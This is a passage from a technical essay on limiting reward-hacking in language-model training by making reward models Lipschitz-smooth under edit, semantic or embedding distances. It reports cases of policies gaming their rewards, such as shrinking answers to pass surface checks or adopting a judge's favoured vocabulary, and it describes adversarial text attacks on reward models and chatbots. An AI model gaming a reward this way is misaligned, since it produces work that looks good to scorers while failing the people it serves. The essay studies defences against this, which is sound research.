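| A–C | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A–D | 7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| B–C | 7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B–D | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C–D | 6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Every pair satisfies the constraint, yet the dangerous answer D scores half a point more than the correct answer A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap corresponds to judges preferring D about 62% of the time. Under semantic distance, the same reward has no finite smoothness bound, because A and B mean the same thing but their scores differ by 0.7.

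The constraint is partly responsible for D's high score. Since B scores 0.7 and D is two edits away, D can't score below 0.5. Training the reward model on more examples where D loses won't help unless B's score falls or A's rises. The error began when the model scored B above A because of B's phrasing, and the constraint then made it give most of that extra score to D, the false statement that resembles B.

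The same constraint permits a correct ranking, for example 0.1 for A and B and 0 for C and D. It doesn't favour either set of scores, so which one the model learns depends on the preference data. Even if the model learns the correct ranking, A can score at most 0.1 above C.

A larger L would allow a bigger penalty for C, but if L is too large, the constraint has no effect. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest scores a reward model gives. Different texts are at least one edit apart, so no pair can violate an edit-distance constraint with L ≥ R. In this example R is 0.7, so a developer could satisfy the constraint with any L of 0.7 or more without changing any scores. A developer who reports that a reward model is Lipschitz under edit distance should therefore report R as well as L.

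### The ceiling on unfamiliar text

A reward model gets its scores for familiar texts from data. For unfamiliar texts, a Lipschitz constraint limits how far the score can stray from those. Suppose the reward matches labelled scores r₁, r₂ and so on for the responses y₁, y₂ and so on. For each of them the constraint gives

r_i − L · d(y, y_i) ≤ r(y) ≤ r_i + L · d(y, y_i)

All of these inequalities hold at once, so the tightest one on each side applies. The result is a ceiling and a floor:

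max over i of (r_i − L · d(y, y_i)) ≤ r(y) ≤ min over i of (r_i + L · d(y, y_i))

*A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces* (2026) uses the same argument with L = 1. Sanjuan, Sánchez Pérez and Arnau explain in *Robust Pair–Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global–Local Transfer* (2026) that the ceiling and floor are themselves L-Lipschitz functions that match all the labels, a classical result by McShane and Whitney. The ceiling is therefore the lowest upper limit that the labels and the constraint imply. They also note that the gap between the ceiling and floor is at most 2L times the distance to the nearest labelled text, so one label close to a new response restricts its score more than many distant ones do.

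The constraint holds the prompt fixed, so only labelled responses to the same prompt can bound a response's reward. Preference data often contain just two such responses per prompt, and a new prompt has none. With no labelled responses, the constraint still limits the differences in reward among candidate responses but puts no ceiling on their overall reward level. The ceiling matters most when developers have just labelled the policy's latest exploits and want to keep nearby variants from scoring highly.

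It also assumes that the labels satisfy the constraint. If people give A a score of 1 and C a score of 0, no reward with L = 0.1 per edit can match both. Sanjuan and colleagues handle such conflicts by letting the fitted values differ from the labels, and they minimise the average misfit plus η times the Lipschitz constant. If misfit is measured by absolute error, the fit can match every label exactly as long as η stays below a threshold set by the data. With the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors, any positive η smooths the labels at least a little. In a reward model, that smoothing may shrink the difference between A and C that the developer wanted to preserve.

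How the ceiling behaves far from the data depends on which distance the constraint uses. Under edit distance it rises with length, because a text of n words is at least n − k edits away from any text of k words. Suppose the labelled responses score between 0 and 1 and none is longer than 200 words. With L = 0.1, the ceiling for a 1,200-word response is at least 100. The constraint doesn't cause scores that high, but it allows them, and a policy can easily lengthen its responses. An edit-distance constraint therefore does little to correct a reward model that already overrates wordy answers.

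With text embeddings of length 1, no text is more than 2 away from any labelled one, so the ceiling is never higher than the lowest labelled score plus 2L, however long the response. But texts with opposite meanings may have nearly the same vector, and then a high score for one puts a high floor under the other. If the instruction to withhold the study drug has a labelled score of 1 and L = 1, the instruction to administer it can't score below 0.72. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) suggests that length makes this worse. It compares how far negation and random character noise move sentence embeddings, and the two are less clearly separated in longer texts. For the older FastText embeddings, the negated sentences were closer to the originals than the noisy copies were.

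Under a semantic distance, a paraphrase of a labelled response gets exactly the labelled score, because the ceiling and the floor coincide. A response with a new meaning may score up to L · D above the lowest label, where D is again the largest semantic distance.

Experiments on reward shaping suggest that a ceiling on the reward is useful. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that lower ceilings substantially reduced reward hacking in training with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, much as a stronger KL penalty did. Those ceilings were the same for every text, whereas a Lipschitz ceiling is lower near texts that people have marked as bad. This should be an advantage when the distance is a good one, but I know of no direct comparison.

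### When the policy can exploit the gap

A reward that is smooth under one distance and sharp under another leads to reward hacking only if the reward model overrates some text, the policy can write that text, and selection is strong enough to favour it.

The error takes one of two forms. In the first, the score varies among equally good texts, as it does between A and B. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which software automatically revised a model's prompt to raise its scores from an automated judge. When one revision adopted vocabulary the judge favoured, the pass rate for the model's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in identifying defects did not change.

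The score may also stay flat while quality falls. This alone doesn't change the policy, but the policy can exploit it when the worse text makes some other rewarded feature easier to get. In *LIFT* (2026), a program gave the language model Qwen2.5-7B a reward of 1 for obeying every instruction about form and wording, and 1/256 otherwise, without checking whether the response answered the question. During GRPO training the median response shrank from 114 words to 18, and by step 390 about 38% of responses scored at least 0.8 with fewer than 30 words. Such instructions are probably easier to obey in a short text, and leaving out the answer didn't lower the reward. In a comparison run whose reward wasn't limited to surface checks, the median stayed above 380 words.

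The policy must also be able to produce the favoured text. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so in practice it matters how often the policy writes this one. If the policy writes it once in 200 attempts, it appears among 16 candidates about 8% of the time and among 1,000 candidates more than 99% of the time. Training can exploit the gap more than best-of-n can, because each update makes a rewarded text more likely in the next round.

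### How much selection gains

Best-of-n gives a simple way to measure the strength of selection. Suppose a policy writes many correct warnings in different words, and their scores are spread evenly over a width w. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, also assume evenly spread scores, since one can rescale most score distributions to that form. On a scale from 0 to 1, all n candidates score below t with probability tⁿ, so the best one scores n/(n + 1) on average. Its expected gain over the mean is

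w · (n/(n + 1) − 1/2)

The edit constraint with L = 0.1 allows a width of w = 0.7 between A and B. At that width, the best of 16 candidates gains about 0.31, although all 16 are equally good. This gain is about three times the largest penalty the constraint allows for deleting "not" from A, so a false answer in a favoured phrasing can beat a true one in an ordinary phrasing.

More candidates add little after that, because the gain can't exceed half the width, or 0.35. Scores that follow a bell curve have no such limit. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives their expected best of N as roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean for large N, which keeps growing with N. A Lipschitz constraint helps by limiting the width to L times the largest distance between the texts. This maximum width is zero for paraphrases under a semantic distance, but it grows with text length under word-level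 edit distance. With L = 0.1, the scores of two 300-word paraphrases may then differ by up to 30 points.

Wahi gives a more general limit, which applies to training and to prompt changes as well as to best-of-n. If the error r − u always lies within an interval of width W, optimisation can raise the average error by at most

W · √(KL/2)

For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the starting policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.84 for 16 candidates. With W = 0.7, the limit on the gain is 0.67, about twice the gain we calculated. This limit is loose, but it holds for any distribution of scores. Developers can therefore reduce exploitation either by narrowing the errors or by selecting less strongly.

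*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the upper tails of the scores for correct and incorrect responses, so the highest scores matter more than the averages. If both sets of scores are normally distributed and those of incorrect responses vary more, a large enough sample tends to contain an incorrect response that outscores every correct one, even if correct responses score higher on average. An edit constraint that leaves the scores of incorrect responses widely spread may therefore pass a test with four candidates but fail with a thousand.

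### When a gap is harmless

Many errors in a reward model have no effect on the policy. If the reward is too high by the same amount for every response to a prompt, best-of-n picks the same response, and the offset also cancels in the KL-penalised objective. Errors too small to change the order of good and bad responses don't make best-of-n pick a bad response over a good one. But the hedging experiment showed that training on such errors can still give the policy a habit that later does damage. A preference for B over A does no harm in itself if the policy only switches to B's wording.

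Khalaf and colleagues show that as selection on an imperfect reward gets stronger, true quality may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. For best-of-n they prove, under their assumptions, that true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. So a developer who can measure true quality at several values of n can look for a single peak and stop there.

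The outcome depends on where the reward model's error lies. Wahi gives an example with five possible outputs whose average true quality is 0.31 before selection. In one version, the reward model overrates two poor outputs that the policy rarely writes. Best-of-n raises true quality to a peak of 0.68 with 8 candidates, then lowers it towards 0.10 as it selects the rarest output more often. In another version, the reward model overrates a worthless output that the policy writes half the time, and true quality falls to 0.18 with just two candidates.

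A KL penalty offers little protection in the second version, because the policy barely has to change to reach the error. Wahi also constructs two sets of policies. The set that moves further from the starting model, with a divergence of 0.28 against 0.013, has the smaller worst-case error because it moves away from the overrated output. For a developer choosing a distance, the most urgent pairs to check are therefore ordinary rephrasings the policy already produces, including those that turn a true statement into a false one.

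## Constraining the reward under embedding norms

"Embedding norm" refers to two different distances. One compares the token vectors of two texts position by position and takes a single norm over all the differences. The other is the distance between the vectors that a text encoder produces, one for each whole text. Standard tools for smoothing neural networks work directly on token vectors, but most points in that space correspond to no text. Whole-text vectors don't have this problem, but a constraint on them helps only if the encoder places the right texts close together.

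### Building a bound layer by layer

A neural network is a chain of layers, and a layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. For multiplication by a weight matrix, this is the matrix's largest singular value, or spectral norm. The functions between the matrices have fixed constants. Luo and colleagues prove that the constant is 1 for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, 1/4 for the sigmoid σ, and 1/2 for softmax, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper bound L on the constant of the whole network. If two matrices have spectral norms of 3 and 2, with a ReLU between them, L is 3 · 1 · 2 = 6.

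This product can be far above the network's true constant, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) point out in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for simple networks. Developers therefore usually have to use an upper bound.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, make the product grow faster. Each block adds its output to its input, giving x + block(x), and the constants of the two terms add up. A block with a constant of 1 can therefore double a distance, and 24 such blocks in a row give a bound of 2²⁴, or about 17 million. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, replace the sum with a weighted average,

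((N − 1)/N) · x + (1/N) · block(x)

where N is the number of layers. Its constant is 1 whenever the block's is.

Constraining the weights is the only common method that guarantees a bound for every input. After every training step, developers shrink any matrix whose spectral norm is over the limit. Spectral normalisation divides the whole matrix by its largest singular value, while the "spectral soft cap" of Newhouse and colleagues mainly reduces the singular values that are too large.

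A gradient penalty is easier to add to existing training code. For a differentiable function on a convex domain, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest norm the gradient reaches anywhere. The developer therefore computes the gradient of the reward with respect to the token vectors at some sampled texts and adds a term such as this one to the loss:

λ · max(0, ‖∇r‖ − L)²

This discourages steep slopes at the sampled points but guarantees nothing elsewhere. The gradient must be taken with respect to the input, whereas *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Newhouse and colleagues note that the two kinds of smoothness are related, since changes to an early layer's weights matter less if the later layers damp their inputs. But smoothness in the parameters doesn't limit the score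 gap between two given texts.

Adversarial training searches for the worst nearby point instead of measuring the slope. It perturbs the token vectors of a real text by the δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, that raises the loss most, then trains on both the perturbed and original vectors. The usual search method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes steps that increase the loss and projects δ back into the ball of radius ε whenever it leaves.

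### Why attention is hard to bound

In an attention layer, the output for each token is a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, passed through a fixed linear map. The weights come from a softmax over dot products between that token's vector and the rest. Kim and colleagues prove that this operation has no global Lipschitz constant.

An example with three tokens shows why. Let each token be a single number, with values 0, s and −s, and let the weight that token i gives to token j be proportional to exp(xᵢxⱼ). The token at 0 has a dot product of zero with every token, so it weights all three equally and its output is their mean, 0. Nudging that token shifts its weights towards s or −s, and its output changes at a rate of (2s² + 1)/3. This rate is 1 when s = 1 and 67 when s = 10, and it grows without limit as s increases.

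Real inputs do have limits. The vocabulary is finite, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out, and transformers contain normalisation layers that restrict the size of each vector before it reaches attention. The constant is then finite, but it depends on the length of the text. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, consider n vectors of length at most R. For masked attention, the kind used in text generators, they prove that the constant is at most

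√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖² R⁴ (n + 1) + n)

where V and A are matrices made from the layer's weights and ‖·‖ is the spectral norm. For large n this grows like √n, and they constructed artificial inputs that reach that rate.

On real text the growth was slower. Castin and colleagues fed passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and from news articles into attention layers, and measured the local constant, the largest stretch for very small changes around a given input. In BERT and in a randomly initialised GPT-2, it grew roughly as n^(1/4). The exception was the trained GPT-2, whose constant could grow faster than √n, apparently because the size of its token vectors correlated with the length of the text.

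If the n^(1/4) trend continued to longer texts, a 1,600-token response would have twice the local constant of a 100-token response in each layer. In a network with 12 attention layers, the product of the constants would rise by a factor of 2¹², or 4,096. The reward's sensitivity probably rises much less than that, but a bound that multiplies the layer constants has to allow for the whole increase. The longest responses therefore determine L, and short answers get a much looser limit than necessary.

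Redesigning attention only partly helps. Kim and colleagues replace the dot products with negative squared distances and require the two weight matrices to be the same. The result has a finite constant over all inputs, but their bound on it still grows roughly as √n · log n. A newer design in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) has a constant of 1 for changes to one token's vector when its context stays fixed. For changes to the context, the constant depends on the range of the inputs. A reward model needs both guarantees, because changing a word changes the context of the other words.

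### What an enforced bound costs

Newhouse and colleagues enforced a Lipschitz bound throughout the training of language models. They averaged instead of adding at the residual connections, removed the normalisation layers, scaled down the dot products in attention and constrained every weight matrix. On Shakespeare's text, a small model with a bound below 2 predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time. Its loss was lower than a well-known public model's, though they caution that the public model may not have been tuned carefully.

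Internet text was much harder. These are the results for models with 145 million parameters:

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | none | 39.4% |
| constrained | 10 | 21.2% |
| constrained | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| constrained, four times as much training text | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

The constraint guarantees only a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is far too large to be a useful limit on reward. However, the model seems to operate far from that worst case. On one large batch of text, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model, so the constraint does change how the network behaves.

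Even the model with a bound of 10 would offer little protection if it were a reward model. Newhouse and colleagues measure distance by the largest change at any one position, and they cap the size of each token vector at 1. Replacing one word can therefore move a text by up to 2, which lets the reward change by up to 20 points when L is 10. Limiting that change to 0.1 points would require an L of 0.05. But replacing every word also moves the text by at most 2, so the rewards of two responses of the same length could never differ by more than 0.1 points. A Euclidean norm over all positions avoids this, because replacing k words can move the text by up to 2√k.

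These models were trained from scratch to predict text, and 145 million parameters is small by current standards. A reward model usually starts from an existing language model whose matrices were never constrained, and shrinking them afterwards would probably damage what the model has learned. Newhouse and colleagues also report that their bound rises quickly with depth unless they hold every matrix to a norm of 1. For a large reward model, the realistic options are gradient penalties and adversarial training, though neither gives a guarantee.

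### The gap between vectors and texts

Both of these methods smooth the reward around points in embedding space, almost none of which are tokens. The perturbations in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) changed the token vectors substantially, yet the nearest token to each perturbed vector was usually still the original one. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes the reverse problem. An optimised vector could disrupt a model's reasoning, but it lost its effect when replaced with real tokens, because their embeddings were too far from it. A policy can only write tokens, so these methods may be protecting the reward against vectors the policy can't produce.

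Real substitutions can lie well outside the region that training covers. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, limited the perturbation of each token to between 5% and 10% of the average length of a token vector. Two perpendicular vectors of average length are 1.41 average lengths apart, which is 14 to 28 times that limit. If no two tokens are within the limit of each other, training inside it never compares two different texts, and the conversion rule from token embeddings to edits cannot be applied. Any smoothness between real texts then has to come from how the network happens to generalise.

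Insertions and deletions also cause difficulty because they change the number of vectors. Answer A, "You should not take ibuprofen with warfarin", has seven words, and C, which lacks the "not", has six. A position-by-position norm compares "not" with "take", "take" with "ibuprofen" and so on, leaving the final "warfarin" unmatched, so five of the seven positions differ. Putting "Okay" in front of an answer shifts every word in the same way, though the advice is unchanged.

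The large distance between A and C is desirable, but it results only from how their tokens happen to line up. If a policy writes "now" instead of "not", the answer becomes just as dangerous, but only one vector changes. The ERP distance aligns the two sequences first, so it handles insertions properly. Ordinary PGD, however, keeps the number of tokens fixed, so it doesn't search over insertions.

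### Whether robustness carries over to real edits

Training on embedding perturbations can still help against edits to real text, because a network that is less sensitive around one token may also be less sensitive between tokens. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) ran the most relevant test in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, which covers reward models and models that rank search results. They trained reward models with one-step PGD on the token vectors and compared this with training on typos, gradient-guided token swaps, inserted sentences and paraphrases.

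Their attacks edited a rejected response until it outscored the chosen one, testing 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps. They also inserted unrelated sentences into chosen responses and counted any rise in score as a success. Training against one kind of change often failed to protect against the others. Inserted sentences exploited weaknesses that neither PGD nor token swaps covered well, as we would expect from a method that only moves existing vectors.

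Combining PGD with typos, token swaps and insertions gave stronger protection than any single method and reduced reward hacking in policies trained against the resulting reward models. The combination left out paraphrases because training on them had added little robustness. PGD doesn't impose a Lipschitz constraint in this setup, because the perturbation is chosen to raise the ranking loss, and a reward model can keep that loss low while its scores for nearby texts still vary by several points.

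Older work shows that whether PGD training helps depends on the attack. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) trained BERT to classify film reviews and then attacked it by substituting words. On the IMDB reviews, PGD training cut one attack's success rate from 59.5% to 43.0% but raised another's from 80.6% to 94.7%. Averaged over four attacks, the success rate was 63.8% with ordinary training, 66.2% with PGD, and 41.6% when they added reviews translated into another language and back. PGD slightly raised accuracy on unaltered reviews, from 93.5% to 93.8%.

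Xhonneux and colleagues found much better transfer when they trained chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Perturbing token vectors during training made the models more resistant on average to real text attacks, such as adding an optimised string to the prompt. Across the models they compared, the loss under embedding attacks was almost perfectly correlated with the loss under one text attack (r = 0.99), but the reported p-value of 0.0075 suggests that the correlation rests on only four data points. After one version of the training, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request still often worked against two of the models. A second version stopped every attack on one of these two models in a test with 40 requests.

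Refusal is probably an easier case than reward. The training target was the same short refusal for every harmful request, so ignoring variations in the prompt did little damage. A reward model has to ignore some small changes and respond strongly to others. *MixAT* (2025) reports that chatbots trained only on embedding perturbations remain vulnerable to stronger text attacks. It instead adds the perturbations to adversarially rewritten prompts.

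Embedding perturbations are attractive mainly because they take less compute than searching for changes to the text. In the experiments by Altinisik and colleagues, fine-tuning on IMDB took 79 minutes normally, 158 minutes with PGD and about 1,500 minutes or more when the training searched for word substitutions. Xhonneux and colleagues needed 299 times less compute than an earlier method based on text attacks. A developer can reasonably add PGD for this reason, but should still test the reward model on real edits. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) does this by following an embedding-space search with a search over tokens.

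### A margin cap based on similarity

Whole-text vectors avoid the alignment problem, because a text of any length gets one vector with a fixed number of entries. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Prior Constraints-based Reward Model Training for Aligning Large Language Models*, used them to limit score gaps between similar responses. The ordinary loss always falls as the margin Δ = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) grows, even if the two responses barely differ. They therefore gave every preference pair a cap,

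Δ* = β₁ / (Sim + β₂) + β₃

and trained the reward model to minimise

−log σ(Δ) − log σ(Δ* − Δ)

The first term is the usual loss, and the second increases as the margin approaches and passes the cap. Sim is the similarity of the two responses, from 0 to 1, so more similar responses get a lower cap. In one version, Sim is 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two vectors that BERT produces from the prompt and each response. In another, Sim is the length of the shorter response divided by that of the longer one.

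Differentiating the loss with respect to Δ gives

σ(Δ − Δ*) − σ(−Δ)

which is zero when Δ = Δ*/2. Below half the cap, training widens the margin, and above it, training narrows the margin. So Δ* works less as a ceiling than as a way of setting a target, and the target is half of Δ*.

For the cosine version, Zhou and colleagues chose β₁ = 20, β₂ = 0.001 and β₃ = −15. If the two responses have identical vectors, Sim is 1 and the cap is

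20/1.001 − 15 ≈ 4.98

The loss then pulls the margin towards 2.5 points, at which judges would prefer one response to the other about 92% of the time. A Lipschitz constraint requires a gap of zero at distance zero, so this method doesn't impose one for any L. The cap would vanish at full similarity only if β₃ were about −19.98. The nearest setting tested was −19, which gives a cap of 0.98. That setting gave 55.2% accuracy on dialogue, compared with 56.5% for the chosen setting and 54.9% for ordinary training. A similarly tight cap with β₁ = 10 gave 52.3%, so it isn't clear whether a version closer to a true constraint would help.

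They compared the two similarity measures with caps that did not depend on the responses. Accuracy in the table is agreement with preference labels, and the win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's output to a reference answer.

| Cap | Dialogue accuracy | Dialogue win rate | Summary accuracy | Summary win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 54.9% | 60.1% | 72.2% | 70.5% |
| cosine | 56.5% | 62.6% | 72.6% | 72.5% |
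| length ratio | 55.9% | 62.3% | 72.5% | 71.9% |
| random | 54.1% | 59.8% | 71.7% | 50.5% |
| fixed | 54.4% | 60.7% | 71.7% | 52.2% |

The cosine cap did best in every column, but the gains are small. The dialogue test had 805 instructions, so an improvement of 2.5 points is about 20 instructions, and the sampling error on a single win rate near 60% is about 1.7 points. The length ratio did nearly as well as the cosine, although it treats any two responses of the same length as identical, so the results are only weak evidence that closeness in meaning produced the gains. The random and fixed caps had a much larger effect on summaries. Accuracy there fell by half a point while win rate fell by roughly 20, so a reward model's accuracy is evidently a poor predictor of what a policy will learn from it.

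The cosine cap probably had little effect in dialogue. Zhou and colleagues plot margins of only 0 to 0.4, while the target for even the most similar pair is 2.5. For such a pair with a margin of 0.2, the extra term makes the push to widen the margin less than 2% weaker. The effect could have been larger if the training pairs had larger margins than the plotted ones. It could also have been larger for summaries, where margins reached about 3.

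### Imposing a real constraint on text vectors

A developer who wants a real Lipschitz constraint can replace the cap with L times the distance between the vectors and penalise any pair that exceeds it. This covers only the pairs seen in training. A stricter approach is to freeze the text encoder e and train a small network g on top of it, so that

r(x, y) = g(e(x, y))

If g has Lipschitz constant L, the reward satisfies |r(y) − r(y′)| ≤ L · ‖e(x, y) − e(x, y′)‖ for every pair of responses. Attention doesn't break this bound because it is inside the encoder, which only defines the distance. Small networks also seem able to stay accurate under a low bound. Newhouse and colleagues trained a simple image classifier with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 that matched the 45% accuracy of an ordinary one with a bound of 7,618.8, and its accuracy fell less as they perturbed the images.

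The constraint is only meaningful if the encoder stays frozen. If the encoder is trained along with the reward, training can move two texts apart to give them different scores, and the constraint reduces to the trivial bound that every reward model with a linear last layer satisfies. But with a frozen encoder, the encoder's mistakes carry over to the reward model, which can't correct them without a larger L.

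### Where text encoders place a negation

For A and C, how far a "not" moves the vector matters most. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, used nine encoders to compare the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and a simple negation. Eight encoders placed the negation closer to the original than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both the same similarity. With bge-base, one of the eight, the cosine was 0.88 for the paraphrase and 0.96 for the negation. If L is just large enough to let the negation lower the reward by one point, the paraphrase can change it by up to 1.7 points. Across the nine encoders, that figure ranges from 1 to 1.7.

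Cao then negated sentences from a large collection of pairs that people had rated for similarity. The cosine between a sentence and its negation was always between about 0.6 and 1. In 99% of the pairs whose sentences were on different topics or nearly so, the negation was closer to the original than the other sentence was, which is harmless for most purposes. But the negation was also closer in 52% of the pairs rated roughly equivalent, and in about 23% of those with the highest ratings.

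That last figure is much better than Frias's result, in which the reversal was closer in all 180 comparisons. The difference probably arises because many close pairs in Cao's collection share most of their words, while Frias's rewrites shared few. B shares only "ibuprofen", "warfarin" and "not" with A, so it is more like Frias's rewrites than those pairs.

Suppose bge-base placed the warfarin answers as it placed the polar bear sentences, with a cosine of 0.96 between A and C and 0.88 between A and B. Zhou and colleagues' formula would then cap the margin between A and the dangerous answer, C, at 7.0 points, and the margin between the two safe answers, A and B, at 8.7. Both caps are too loose to matter much, but the larger one should apply to the safe and dangerous pair. A strict constraint would also put the caps in the wrong order, whatever the value of L.

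The encoders do represent negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports that adding "not" moved the vector by 31% of its length in the text encoder of a model that matches images with captions. The direction of the move was fairly consistent across concepts. But a plain distance weights all directions equally, so a change of wording can easily add more distance than a negation does.

Cao's remedy is to give the dimensions of the vector different weights. For each dimension k, Cao measures how much it adds to the cosine between a sentence and its paraphrase, subtracts what it adds to the cosine with the negation, and averages the result over many examples to get v̄ₖ. The weight is then

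wₖ = exp(a · v̄ₖ) / Σᵢ exp(a · v̄ᵢ)

where a larger a puts more emphasis on the dimensions that detect negation. This substantially improved the handling of negation without retraining the encoder. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) takes the other route and fine-tunes encoders on examples of negated and hedged sentences written by a language model.

Either could bring A closer to B than to C. But Cao applies the weights only in tasks that depend on negation and keeps the original vectors for the rest, because emphasising negation loses some information about topic. A reward model can't switch between weighted and original vectors. An answer to the warfarin question can be dangerous because it lacks a "not" or because it recommends the wrong drug, and the same distance has to detect both errors.

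## Constraining the reward under edit distance

Edit distance doesn't depend on an encoder, so developers don't have to rely on a model to determine which texts are close, and training can't change the distances. It also aligns two texts before comparing them, so an added "Okay" increases the distance by only one word. The developer still has to decide what counts as one edit and then find a way to bound how much the reward changes per edit when the network works on vectors.

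### Characters, tokens or words

Deleting "not" from A, the correct warning about ibuprofen and warfarin, gives C. This is one edit if we count words and four if we count characters, because a space is deleted too. A one-character typo is one edit either way. With a bound of 0.1 per character, C could score up to 0.4 below A, while a typo could change the score by at most 0.1. That is slightly better than a bound of 0.1 per word, which limits both changes to 0.1. But replacing "not" with "now" or changing a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg is also a single character edit, so it could change the score by at most 0.1.

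A bound on how much the reward can change per word edit implies a bound per character edit, and vice versa. One character edit amounts to at most two word edits. The maximum occurs when adding or removing a space splits one word into two or joins two into one. A bound of L per word edit therefore implies a bound of 2L per character edit. If the longest word has w characters, inserting it takes w + 1 character edits, including one for the space, so a bound of L per character edit implies a bound of (w + 1)L per word edit. With twelve-letter words, a bound of 0.1 per character edit allows a change of 1.3 per word edit.

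Token edits are harder to count because a typo can make the tokenizer break a familiar word into several unfamiliar pieces, so one wrong character may count as several edits. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using one tokenizer to define edits and another inside the model. It counts edits to words split at spaces, although its model takes smaller pieces as input.

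A developer can also set the distance for some changes to exactly zero by normalizing the text before the model processes it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues convert capital letters to lower case, so a change of case can't affect the output. Removing repeated spaces would work the same way. Normalizing takes almost no extra work, but it is only safe where the removed feature never matters, and spacing does matter in Python code.

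### Why interval methods fail when length varies

Before Lipschitz bounds, researchers usually proved that a text classifier was robust with interval bound propagation. This method sets a lower and an upper limit on each input number and computes the resulting limits layer by layer up to the output. For example, if an input lies between 1 and 3 and its weight is −2, the product lies between −6 and −2, and a ReLU maps that whole range to 0. If the correct class still scores highest under the least favourable output values, no input within the limits can change the label.

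The method needs a fixed number of inputs, and an insertion or deletion changes that number. It fails even if only substitutions are allowed. An attacker may replace any one character, so the limits at each position have to cover the whole alphabet. Together, those limits cover every text of that length, including those in which every character has been replaced. The proof would have to hold for all of them, which is impossible for a useful classifier.

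Some researchers get around this by allowing only swaps between listed synonyms. Another workaround runs the first part of the network on every text one edit away and sets the limits only after the network has combined the positions. Abad Rocamora and colleagues adapted this second workaround to insertions and deletions as a baseline. A text from AG-News, a collection of short news items sorted by topic, can have up to 85,686 neighbours one character edit away. The baseline took about 32 seconds per text, slightly longer than checking every neighbour's label, and it couldn't handle two edits.

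### How one edit spreads through a network

LipsLev, the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, instead multiplies one factor per layer, like the product bound for ordinary networks. Levenshtein distance compares symbols, but the layers produce sequences of vectors, so LipsLev compares those sequences using the ERP distance, which measures the size of each edit by the vectors it changes.

The ERP distance between two sequences of vectors is the smallest total position-by-position difference that can be reached by padding them with zeros. For example, if the vectors are single numbers, the ERP distance between (1, 3) and (3) is 1, because padding (3) to (0, 3) lines up the 3s, which amounts to deleting the 1. Without that padding, comparing the sequences position by position gives |1 − 3| + |3| = 5. If each character has its own vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and we measure vectors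 by their largest entry, the ERP distance equals the Levenshtein distance.

Their classifiers turn characters into vectors, pass them through one or more convolutional layers, add up the results over all positions and apply a final layer of weights. A convolutional layer slides a filter of width q along the sequence. At each position it multiplies q neighbouring vectors by the matrices K₁ to K_q and adds the products. Theorem 4.3 bounds the margin g, the score of one class minus that of another, for any two texts P and Q:

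|g(P) − g(Q)| ≤ ‖w₁ − w₂‖ · M(K) · M(E) · d(P, Q)

Here is where each factor comes from:

- M(E) is the most that one character edit can add to the ERP distance between the embedded texts. It is the conversion factor M from the table of distances above.
- M(K) is the sum of the norms of K₁ to K_q. A vector enters q successive windows, once through each matrix, so a change to it can reach the output q times. With several convolutional layers, there is one such factor for each.
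- Adding up the positions contributes a factor of 1, since two sums can't differ by more than the ERP distance between the sequences. ReLU also contributes 1.
- ‖w₁ − w₂‖ measures how differently the final layer weights the two classes.

The step for convolutional layers is correct for substitutions but has a gap for insertions and deletions. For example, a filter of width 2 that adds neighbouring numbers, with zeros beyond the ends, turns (1, 1) into (1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 1) into (1, 1, 1, 1). The inputs are at ERP distance 0, because inserting a zero adds nothing to the distance, but the outputs are at distance 2. An insertion separates vectors that shared a window, and the ERP distance doesn't measure that separation.

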